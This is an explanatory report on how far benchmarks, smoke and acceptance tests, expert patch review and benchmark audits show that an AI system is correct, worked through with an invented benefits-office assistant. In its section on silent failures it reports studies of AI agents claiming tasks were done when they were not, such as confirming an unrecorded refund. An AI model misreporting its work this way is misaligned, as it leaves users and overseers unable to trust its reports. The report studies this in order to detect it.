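# What benchmarks, demonstrations, acceptance tests and user surveys show about whether an AI system is correct

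## What it means for an AI system to be correct, and how a test result supports a claim

An AI system is correct to the extent that its outputs meet stated requirements. A vendor can usually offer an organisation that is considering a system several kinds of evidence: the software runs, it passed scripted tests, it scored well on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with known answers), it did well in a demonstration, and its users like it. What these observations show about correctness depends on the claim they are used to support and on what else must be true for that claim to follow. Educational researchers have faced the same difficulty with examinations for about a century, and much of the theory that AI evaluators now use comes from them.

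### Correctness as a relation

In this report, a case is one unit of work that the system receives, such as a letter to answer or a consultation to summarise. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, the vendor sells it, and the developer built it. An output is correct if it meets the stated requirement for its case. Correctness therefore depends on the output, the case and the requirement, and it makes little sense to speak of it while any of the three is vague. A reply telling a claimant that she may work sixteen hours a week without losing her allowance can be right for her but wrong for her neighbour. If the office also requires every reply to cite the regulation behind it, the same reply without a citation is wrong for her as well.

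Computer science has long used the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner as saying that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the two disagree, the artefact has to change. The international quality standard for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision its purpose needs. A note to the definition warns that AI systems do not usually achieve functional correctness in all circumstances, and the draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, keeps the warning.

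In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, where it carries them out and still fails at the task. Errors of conclusion can arise from a poor specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone app meant to block nuisance calls. Its specification requires it to check each caller against a blacklist and update the list every few days. An app that follows this exactly will let through a call centre that changed its number yesterday. The app is correct by its specification but its owner still gets the call, so a deployer who wants correctness to be useful has to define the requirement carefully.

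Usefulness and correctness don't always go together. A draft with one wrong date may save a clerk ten minutes if she spots the error, and a faultless nine-page answer may go unread. Whether users like an answer is even less closely tied to correctness, because liking is the reader's reaction, and most people who ask a question don't know the answer and so may not notice a mistake.

### Why wrong outputs are hard to see

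Most wrong outputs from current AI systems come without a crash or an error message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, report a job as done when it is not. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a program compares the database with the state the task required, so the result does not depend on anything the agent wrote. The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent still reported success in its closing message. In one example, the agent confirmed a $686 refund that was not recorded in the database.

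In the telecom tasks, the share was 3%. The simulated customer could check the state of things independently there, and Advani suggests that this kept false reports down, though one such setting is not enough to establish that. On a second benchmark, with older models, the share was 75.8% of the failed runs in which the agent had recorded a verdict on its own work. These figures are all shares of failures. As a share of all customer-service runs, false success was about 6%, which some deployers could accept if they knew about it. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several agents work together, reports a similar pattern. About 75% of the failures were plausible-looking outputs with no error signal, and only manual inspection revealed them.

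The other complication is that the same input can produce different outputs. ISO gives this as one reason AI needed its own quality standard. In an experiment in *The Great Pretender* (2026), researchers sent each prompt ten times to two commercial models with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical text 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. Outputs can differ and still be correct, however. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct; the differences were in things like variable names and comments.

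The worrying case is a verdict that changes from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how consistent the verdicts are. The evaluator runs each task several times, calculates (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the results over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

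Suppose two systems are both right 80% of the time. One succeeds on every run of 80% of the tasks and fails on every run of the rest, which gives it a consistency score of 1. The other succeeds on 80% of its runs of each task, which gives it a score of 0.36. A deployer can learn which tasks to keep away from the first system, but the second is equally unreliable on every task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in consistency and related kinds of reliability.

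For these reasons, "is the system correct?" is seldom a good question. Single outputs are correct or incorrect, while a system has an error rate, which is the share of cases in the target population on which its output is incorrect. The target population is all the cases the system will meet in the deployer's use, in the proportions in which they will arrive. Nobody can observe the error rate before the system goes into use, so it has to be inferred.

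### From a test result to a conclusion

Michael Kane, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, set out the most influential account of such inferences in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 2013. On this argument-based account, validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of a test score, and it is a mistake to call a test valid as such. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carried the approach over to machine learning and put its core into one line:

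$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

$M$ is the measurement, $A$ is a set of assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. If a system answered 180 of 200 questions correctly, that is a fact about those 200 questions on that day, and any further conclusion depends on at least one assumption in $A$. An evaluator therefore states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

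Some philosophers instead hold that validity is a property of the instrument, which is valid if, for example, the quality it is meant to measure causes the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard this view as compatible with the argument-based one, because it concerns what validity is, while the argument-based view concerns how anyone could know about it. A deployer mostly needs the argument-based view.

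The simplest conclusion has an exact form. Write $f$ for the system, $x_i$ for the $i$-th test case, $y_i$ for its right answer, and $\ell$ for a function that compares the output with the right answer and returns a penalty. The empirical error, the one observed on a sample of $n$ cases, is the average penalty:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for an incorrect output and 0 for a correct one, $\hat{R}(f)$ is just the share of test cases that the system got wrong. The expected error is the same average over the whole population that the cases came from:

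$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big],$$

where $(X, Y)$ is a case picked at random from that population, together with its right answer. For a system whose outputs vary, the average has to cover repeated runs as well. With the 0-or-1 penalty, $R(f)$ equals the deployer's error rate if the population in the formula is the deployer's target population, and otherwise it is the error rate of some other body of work. The formulas also take $y_i$ for granted, although for a written reply it can be hard to know what the right answer is.

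Getting from $\hat{R}(f)$ to a purchase takes up to three steps.

- Generalisation is the step from results on a sample of cases to the population from which the sample came, that is, from $\hat{R}(f)$ to $R(f)$. It holds if the test cases are independent of the system, come at random from one population and are numerous enough.
- Extrapolation is the step from results on one population of cases to a different population, for instance from published exam questions to a deployer's incoming mail. A larger sample of exam questions does nothing to support it.
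- Decision is the step from a belief about performance to an action, such as buying the system or letting it work without review. It brings in costs, alternatives and the people affected.

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, add a step before these, from the performance to the mark a grader gives it. They use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen to show why the decision step needs its own support. The test is reliable, and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, the result leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. The measurement is just as good in patients who have already been treated for prostate cancer, but there its use is justified because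 it is a useful marker of the disease.

### Narrow claims and wide claims

Evidence that fully supports a narrow claim can fail to support a broader one that sounds similar. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "green if first examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue", so the observations cannot show which description is right. In the same way, a run of right answers on a legal benchmark fits "good at legal reasoning", "good at questions about a text that comes with the question" and "good at questions from familiar sources". These descriptions predict the same results on every test item but different results on the first real research request, so adding more items of the same type will not show which one is right.

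Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts and citations) on the grounds that the tools look up documents before answering. A later evaluation, with its plan registered in advance, measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The tools' design supported the narrower claim that they consulted documents.

Kane compared the steps of an argument to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of any one is enough to defeat the conclusion. Reynolds points out that an argument can also fail when each step is sound but one does not lead to the next. For example, one study might show that a model answers questions about supplied legal texts well, and another that memos are reliable after a lawyer has reviewed them. Both concern "legal work", but the first result need not be a premise of the second, because the studies differ in system, cases and outcome.

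Consider three things that a buyer might hear about a single system, in rising order of what they demand as evidence.

The claim that an AI system can do a task requires only one correct output on a case of the relevant kind, checked by someone competent. The claim remains true however often the system fails on other cases, so it is of little use to a deployer.

A claim that one system does better than another requires results for both on the same cases. Such comparisons can hold up on new data better than scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. A buyer could have relied on the original results to rank the models, but would have badly underestimated each one's error rate. Even the better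 of two systems may be too inaccurate to use.

The claim "It errs on fewer than 2% of our cases" specifies a rate, a population and, through the word "errs", a requirement. The evidence for it must come from a sample of the deployer's target population, or from other cases if someone has defended the extrapolation, and the marking must follow the deployer's own requirement. This is the only one of the three claims that a deployer can weigh against the consequences of a mistake. It does not imply the second claim, because a rival system might err on fewer than 1%.

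In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 written questions a month about eligibility. Of these, 90% are routine and 10% are complex, for instance because the claimant has income from two countries or a recent change in the household. A vendor offers the office an assistant that drafts the replies. Each question is a case, and the target population is all the questions the office receives, in that nine-to-one mix. The requirement might be that a reply states the claimant's entitlement under the rules in force and includes everything the claimant has to do. Before it accepts the assistant, the office wants to know what share of the drafts would fail that requirement.

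## Running without errors and passing scripted tests

Before the benefits office has any figure for the assistant's accuracy, it can check whether the software starts, returns drafts in the right format, passes the vendor's automated tests, and gets through the scenarios that the office runs before signing off. Each check is more demanding than the last, but a wrong reply can pass all four.

### Four checks before sign-off

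The easiest check is whether the software starts. Staff install it, log in and check that the assistant connects to the mailbox and the case files. A failure usually means something is missing, such as a network permission or a licence. A successful start is no evidence that the drafts will be correct, because the assistant hasn't written any yet.

In a smoke test, engineers send the system a few simple inputs and check that the output has the right form. The name comes from hardware testing, where engineers switched on a new circuit and looked for smoke. For the assistant, a small program might check that a reply arrives within thirty seconds, carries the claimant's reference number and fits the letter template. These checks don't involve benefits law, so they are easy to run, but a tidy letter stating the wrong entitlement will pass them. The message in Advani's study that confirmed a $686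 refund that was missing from the database would also pass.

Formal mathematics is a partial exception. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a file that builds without errors or gaps contains a valid proof of what it states. There is no equivalent checker for a letter about benefits. Even in Lean, a contribution that builds may not be accepted into Mathlib, the language's main library of mathematics. *MathlibPR* (2026) is a benchmark made from contributions to Mathlib. Every version in it builds, but some had to be revised before reviewers would accept them, and others never got in.

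The third check is the developer's own automated tests. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, sorts tests into levels in its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024). Component tests check one part in isolation, integration tests check the connections between parts, and system tests check the whole product. In regression testing, developers rerun old tests after each change to see whether it damaged something that used to work.

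Wrong outputs pass scripted tests when no test covers them or when a test is too weak to catch them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined weak tests in fixes that AI coding agents had written to make software faster and that the software's maintainers had accepted. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so a pass could not show that the fix worked. Researchers measured the speed of 30 accepted fixes and found that 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. A coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition guards against such weak tests by running an agent's tests on the original, faulty code and requiring them to fail (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A buyer can likewise ask a vendor whether its tests would fail if the system were broken.

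The buyer's acceptance test comes last. ISTQB says its two aims are validation and "demonstrating readiness for deployment", which means showing that the system meets its users' business needs. Ideally, those users run the test themselves. Validation checks whether a system meets people's needs in the setting where they will use it, whereas verification checks it against its specified requirements. ISTQB also warns against assuming that a system will help the customer because the team has tested every specified requirement and fixed every defect it found, a mistake it calls the "absence-of-defects fallacy".

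The definition covers the purpose of acceptance testing but not the method. In practice, testers often use a script, which is a fixed list of scenarios with expected results. The benefits office might write twenty scenarios. In one, a claimant starts a job of twelve hours a week, and the draft should tell her that she keeps her allowance and has to report her wages.

FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, proposes two changes to scripted tests for AI. Because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, the tester should check that a reply contains or leaves out certain information instead of expecting an exact match. A lower pass rate may also be acceptable for AI than for conventional projects, which often aim for every test to pass.

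Both changes are sensible, but each has a drawback. A draft that makes the two required statements and then adds a wrong deadline will pass unless the script rules out that deadline. A pass rate depends on which scenarios were chosen, so the office can't infer the error rate on its own mail from a score of 19 out of 20 on invented ones. FINOS also recommends test data that represents what the system will handle in real operations. An office that followed this advice would soon be testing on its own letters, which is a much stronger test.

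### Why one scenario can speak for many in conventional software

Acceptance scripts come from conventional software testing, where a few tests can be good evidence. Suppose the office already has a conventional program that tells caseworkers whether a claimant's working hours affect her allowance, which she keeps if she works up to sixteen hours a week. A tester uses equivalence partitioning, which means dividing the inputs into classes that she expects the program to process in the same way, in this case "sixteen hours or fewer" and "more than sixteen". ISTQB teaches that one test per class is sufficient, because a defect that affects one member should affect them all. If the program gives the right answer for ten hours, it should also do so for eleven, since both numbers go through the same line of code.

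Programmers make many of their mistakes at the edges of a class, so testers add values there. Suppose, to adapt an ISTQB example, that a programmer writes "hours = 16" instead of "hours ≤ 16". Tests at 16 and 17 would both pass, but a test at a lower value, such as 15, would expose the mistake. For rules with several conditions, testers draw up a decision table with one column for each possible combination. Five yes-or-no conditions give $2^5 = 32$ columns, and each new condition doubles the number, but the table is still manageable for many office rules.

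This reasoning has the form $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$ from the previous section. The measurement $M$ is a pass on one value, the assumption $A$ is that the program treats all members of the class alike, and the conclusion $I$ is that the program handles the whole class. In conventional software, somebody can check $A$ by finding the comparison with 16 in the code and confirming that no other line makes an exception for eleven hours. ISTQB cautions that it is often complicated to work out how software will treat different values, so the assumption can still fail.

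### Why the reasoning fails for a learned model

A language model contains no line of code that compares hours with sixteen. It calculates its reply from every word of a letter, using a very large number of numerical parameters set during training. One claimant might write "I work 12 hours a week" and another that she does three four-hour shifts in her sister's shop. A caseworker would put both letters in the same class, but they are different inputs to the model, which might get the first right and treat the second claimant as self-employed. A tester can still sort letters into classes based on the benefits rules, but nothing in the way the model was built guarantees that it follows those classes. The tester also can't check this by reading the parameters, as they could by reading the code.

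The assumption can be false even for a class containing only one letter, because the system may answer the same letter correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Passing once then shows only that the system can answer that letter correctly.

Passing a scripted scenario is some evidence about similar letters, since a model that handles one question about part-time work well probably handles many others. The office can find out how many only by trying more letters of the same sort. Scripted scenarios are also likely to be easier than real mail, because they tend to contain complete, tidy questions about one issue each, whereas a real claimant may leave out an essential fact. If the vendor sees the script in advance, its engineers can adjust the assistant until all twenty scenarios pass, and the passes are then evidence about little beyond those twenty scenarios. Even if the twenty were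 a random sample of the mail, an assistant that gets one letter in twenty wrong would have about a 36% chance of a perfect result ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and he repeated the point in *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture. Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. Even with infinitely many inputs, tests can prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tried.

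Neither exception helps the office much. Nobody can list every letter that claimants might write, and where replies vary from run to run, one correct reply does not prove that the next reply to the same letter will be correct. Dijkstra had in mind programs that a person could read and reason about, and he wanted programmers to do more of that reasoning. Such reasoning is mostly impossible with a learned model, so the limits of testing matter more.

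### Hidden tests compared with expert reviewers

In programming, experts can measure how much a good set of automated tests misses by reviewing work that has already passed. The best-known example uses SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding agents. Each task starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source project. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before anyone addressed it, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, while the others passed both before and after. The patch succeeds only if all these tests pass.

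SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened, partly to remove tests that would reject valid fixes. Later audits still found faulty tasks. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a similar benchmark, has an explicit rule that any reasonable fix should pass the hidden tests. Four reviewers checked 50 of its bugs against this rule. A majority judged each of the 50 compliant, and all four agreed on 47. Such checks help prevent tests from rejecting valid fixes, but they do not show that the tests catch faulty ones.

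In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of that second question. It recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. (By the counts in METR's appendix, 265 of the patches had passed the automated grader. The total seems to include 31 failing patches that maintainers reviewed as a side check.)

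The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR counted every patch that failed the automated grader as a rejection. The side check supports this assumption, since the grader wrongly rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 tasks, though METR did not choose those patches at random.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

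After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply an average automated score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. In METR's summary, maintainers would not accept roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

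The 68% is the least certain number in the calculation. It is based on 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out its uncertainty. A conventional 95% interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. The gap clearly exists, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests. METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly over time than the automated score, but treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when only the leading models of each period are counted.

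How far the gap reflects incorrect code depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. METR sorted the reasons into poor code quality, damage to other code, failure of the core function, and no recorded reason. A patch with poor code quality, such as bad style or disregard for the project's conventions, may still do what the bug report asked. A patch with a core failure did not solve the problem or had bugs of its own, even though it passed every hidden test. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR described such failures as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches with core failures that the tests had missed, while GPT-5 did notably worse than the Claude models on code quality.

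The 24 points are therefore not the share of patches that don't work, but not all the quality complaints are matters of taste either. Lu and colleagues give an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to route every warning message in a program through one new function. For longer messages, the model sent the first line through the function and printed the remaining lines directly, which produced the same output on the screen. But if a developer later changes where the function sends its warnings, the remaining lines will go to the wrong place. If the requirement covers the code's upkeep as well as its current behaviour, the patch is incorrect, and a test that checks only the screen output can't detect the error.

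METR does not claim that the study establishes a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might have removed many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the project's usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

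The models in the study are now old. The closest newer evidence is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which scores patches against criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects. A patch that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. On the previous version of the benchmark, which had smaller tasks and less extensive criteria, the same models scored 54.6% and 53.3%. These scores are weighted marks, not acceptance rates, and Cognition sells a coding agent. The results suggest that strong models still often miss maintainers' standards on demanding work, but they don't show whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed, because nobody has given the newer models' test-passing patches the same blinded review.

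Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect measure of correctness. Based on a manual inspection of 717 AI contributions, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes that acceptance or rejection alone is not enough to judge an agent, because the outcome also depends on how a project works and how much its people helped. Research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected contributions. Acceptance can also mislead, as it did with the performance fixes that made nothing faster. METR avoids some of these problems by asking maintainers directly for a judgement and a reason, and by measuring how they treat human work.

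### What a pass or a failure establishes

The benefits office is buying a language model along with conventional software that fetches each letter, finds the case file, checks who may open it and places the draft in a template. The older reasoning about classes still holds for this software, so scripted tests are good evidence about it. If the system refuses a protected file to one clerk without clearance, it will very probably refuse it to others with the same access rights. Passing the four checks can establish that the assistant works with the office's other systems, that permissions are set properly and that drafts arrive in a usable format. Rerunning old tests after an update can also show that known faults in the surrounding software have not come back. A clean rerun is weaker evidence about faults in the drafts, because it covers only the letters in the test and the replies the model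 gave that time.

A failure is far more conclusive than a pass if the expected result was right. Lu and colleagues note that tests can reject correct code because they require an exact error message or a particular function name, and a caseworker can likewise write last year's earnings limit into a scenario. Once the office has ruled out such errors in the test, an assistant that can't open the case file or shows it to the wrong clerk is not ready for use, even if it does well on other evidence. A wrong draft in one scenario proves that the assistant can make that mistake but not how often it will do so in 10,000 letters a month, and the office may decide to accept a low rate.

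## Benchmark scores

Scripted scenarios can show that the benefits office's assistant makes a particular mistake, but not how often. A benchmark score is a rate, so it seems closer to what the office wants. If the vendor's brochure lists a score of 90% for the underlying model on a set of legal questions, the model got one question in ten wrong. The office still has to work out what that implies about how often the assistant will make mistakes with claimants' letters.

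### What goes into a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test data combined with a scoring method, which a research community typically adopts as a shared way to compare models. The paper, by researchers at the European Commission, reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks.

GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science test, illustrates the parts of a benchmark. Its items are 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and its answer key gives the right option for each. The metric, the rule for marking a response, awards one point for the right letter and none for a wrong one, and the score is the average mark. Whoever runs the test also has to choose a set-up, meaning the instructions that go with each question, the temperature, the version of the model and the company whose servers run it.

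Random guessing would get about 25% on four-option questions, so the research group Epoch AI rescales scores on such tests to set guessing at zero. On that scale, a raw score of 60% becomes 47%.

The average also doesn't show which items a model missed. Two assistants might both score 90%, though one makes scattered errors and the other fails every question about claimants with income from two countries. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result on every item, because faulty questions and signs of memorisation are nearly impossible to detect from an average. The paper's archive holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, so the proposal is practical.

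### When a score holds for similar items

The first section listed Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions for generalising from the error on a sample, $\hat{R}(f)$, to the expected error over the population the sample comes from, $R(f)$.

The benchmark questions must be independent of the model. Training on them violates this condition outright. Trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best violates it to a lesser degree. Suppose that each of twenty versions would get 80% of all possible questions right. On a 200-question benchmark, their scores would differ by chance, and if their errors were unrelated, the best would score about 85%. The developer would then publish a score about five percentage points too high, even without cheating.

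The items must also be a random sample from one population. Whether they are depends on how the benchmark's makers gathered them, which nobody can check from the scores. If the makers took the questions from an existing exam, the score generalises at best to other questions the same examiners might have set.

A benchmark also needs enough questions to give a precise score. GPQA-Diamond has 198, so a score of 77% has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model averaged between 74% and 80% on it, depending on the prompt and temperature. The test was too small to show whether these settings made any difference.

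These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, some dependence between the model and the items may only mean that the evaluator needs more items to reach the same precision.

If all three hold, the office has an error rate for questions like the benchmark's. To apply it to the mail, the office must assume that the assistant errs as often on letters as on those questions. One reason to doubt this is that the mix of cases may differ. If the assistant got 2% of routine questions and 30% of complex ones wrong, a benchmark with equal numbers of each would show an error rate of 16%, but the rate in the office's mix of nine routine letters to one complex letter would be 4.8%. A benchmark of routine questions alone would show 2%.

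If the benchmark's makers published separate results for the two kinds, the office could correct for the mix, but it would still be assuming that the benchmark's complex questions are as hard as its own complex letters. The marking may also differ. A multiple-choice test gives full marks for choosing the right option, whereas the office requires a draft that states the entitlement and everything the claimant must do. A model could choose the right option every time and still leave out the duty to report wages in a draft.

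### Why rankings survive a change of test better than scores

The best-known evidence on how scores change when the test changes is the recreation of ImageNet mentioned in the first section. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original makers' method as closely as they could. To collect 10,000 new pictures, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original instructions for picking out images of each object. They then used both sets to test models from about a decade of research.

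The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new pictures. Drops of 11 to 14 points are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to small differences in difficulty between the two sets of pictures. They had first suspected that years of tuning on the same test set had inflated the original scores. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most opportunity to tune them. But the newest models lost slightly less than older ones, and each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

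They supported this by building three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how readily the workers had recognised the object. Compared with the original test, models scored about 2 points higher on the set with the most recognisable pictures and about 12 points lower on the set that best matched the original in recognisability. This 14-point spread is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the modern networks in the study, and it came from a detail of data collection that few people who quote an ImageNet score would know about.

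The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this could happen, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose that each model $j$ has a single level of skill $s_j$, and that picture difficulty is spread along a bell curve centred on $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that the chance of a correct answer on a picture of difficulty $\tau$ is $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model's accuracy on the whole test set is then

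$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

A harder test has a larger $\mu$, which lowers every model's accuracy, but the more skilled model still scores higher. Suppose two models have skills of 1.5 and 1.2. On a test with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, they score 86% and 80%. If $\mu$ rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 69%. Someone who used the first scores to predict performance on the harder test would rank the models correctly but underestimate both error rates.

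The argument depends on skill being a single number. Suppose that assistant A gets 1% of routine questions and 40% of complex ones wrong, while assistant B gets 2% and 20% wrong. A would score higher on a benchmark of routine questions. But the office would be better off with B, because 10% of its letters contain complex questions, so A would get 4.9% of all letters wrong and B 3.8%.

Close rankings also change easily. The model that came first on the original ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model that had been fourth, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first.

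Rankings of language models may not be as stable. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that the evidence for stable rankings comes from models trained on the same data, as the ImageNet models largely were. Each developer of a commercial language model uses its own data, and some models will have had more practice than others at a given type of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two benchmarks of mathematical word problems ranked the same models differently, but the rankings became much more alike after the researchers prepared every model equally for the tests. Part of a model's lead on a benchmark may therefore reflect familiarity with that kind of test.

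Some recent results are more encouraging. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. It compares how 12 models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on real changes whose outcomes were known. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92. The same five models ranked highest in both and the same three ranked lowest, though one model fell from second to fifth. The 95% interval for the correlation extends down to 0.50, so the true agreement could be much weaker.

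*SHELF* (2026) also found that 24 models for sorting texts by subject ranked in a similar order on artificial library records and on two collections of real ones. Neither study is about drafting letters, but both compared an artificial test with real material, as a buyer has to do.

### Shortlisting and tracking progress

Benchmarks began as a way to measure progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace them to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded early AI research because of grand promises and could not tell whether the field was advancing. In the late 1980s it started to require shared, concrete problems and to judge systems on data that their builders had not seen. ImageNet later served the same purpose for image recognition, where the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The improvement carried over to other collections of images, though those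 figures don't measure the error rate on a user's own photographs.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) is about Moritz Hardt's recent book on benchmarks, which he considers fundamentally broken but fixable. He defends them largely on the grounds that rankings have often stayed the same across datasets and tasks when scores have changed.

Buyers can therefore use benchmarks to draw up a shortlist. An office with twenty candidates can't test them all on its own letters, and it loses little by dropping those that do badly on every relevant benchmark. If the ranking is off by a place or two, the best system will probably still be in a shortlist of five, but an office that simply bought the top scorer could choose the wrong one.

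The office should look at several benchmarks when it compares models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 attempts by AI agents at tasks from 22 benchmarks. They estimated the reliability of rankings, meaning roughly the share of the variation in scores due to lasting differences between models. For ranking models across diverse tasks, reliability was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks came from nine. Adding more tasks of the same kind to one benchmark helped much less, because a model that happens to suit that benchmark keeps its advantage however long the test is.

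Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that the leading models now come close to full marks on most benchmarks within months, and on very good ones within a year or two. After that, the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models, and mistakes in the test may account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

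### Faulty items and contamination

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated that possibility for the coding benchmark described in the previous section, which grades patches with hidden tests. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

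The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Choosing problems this way also made the audit likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

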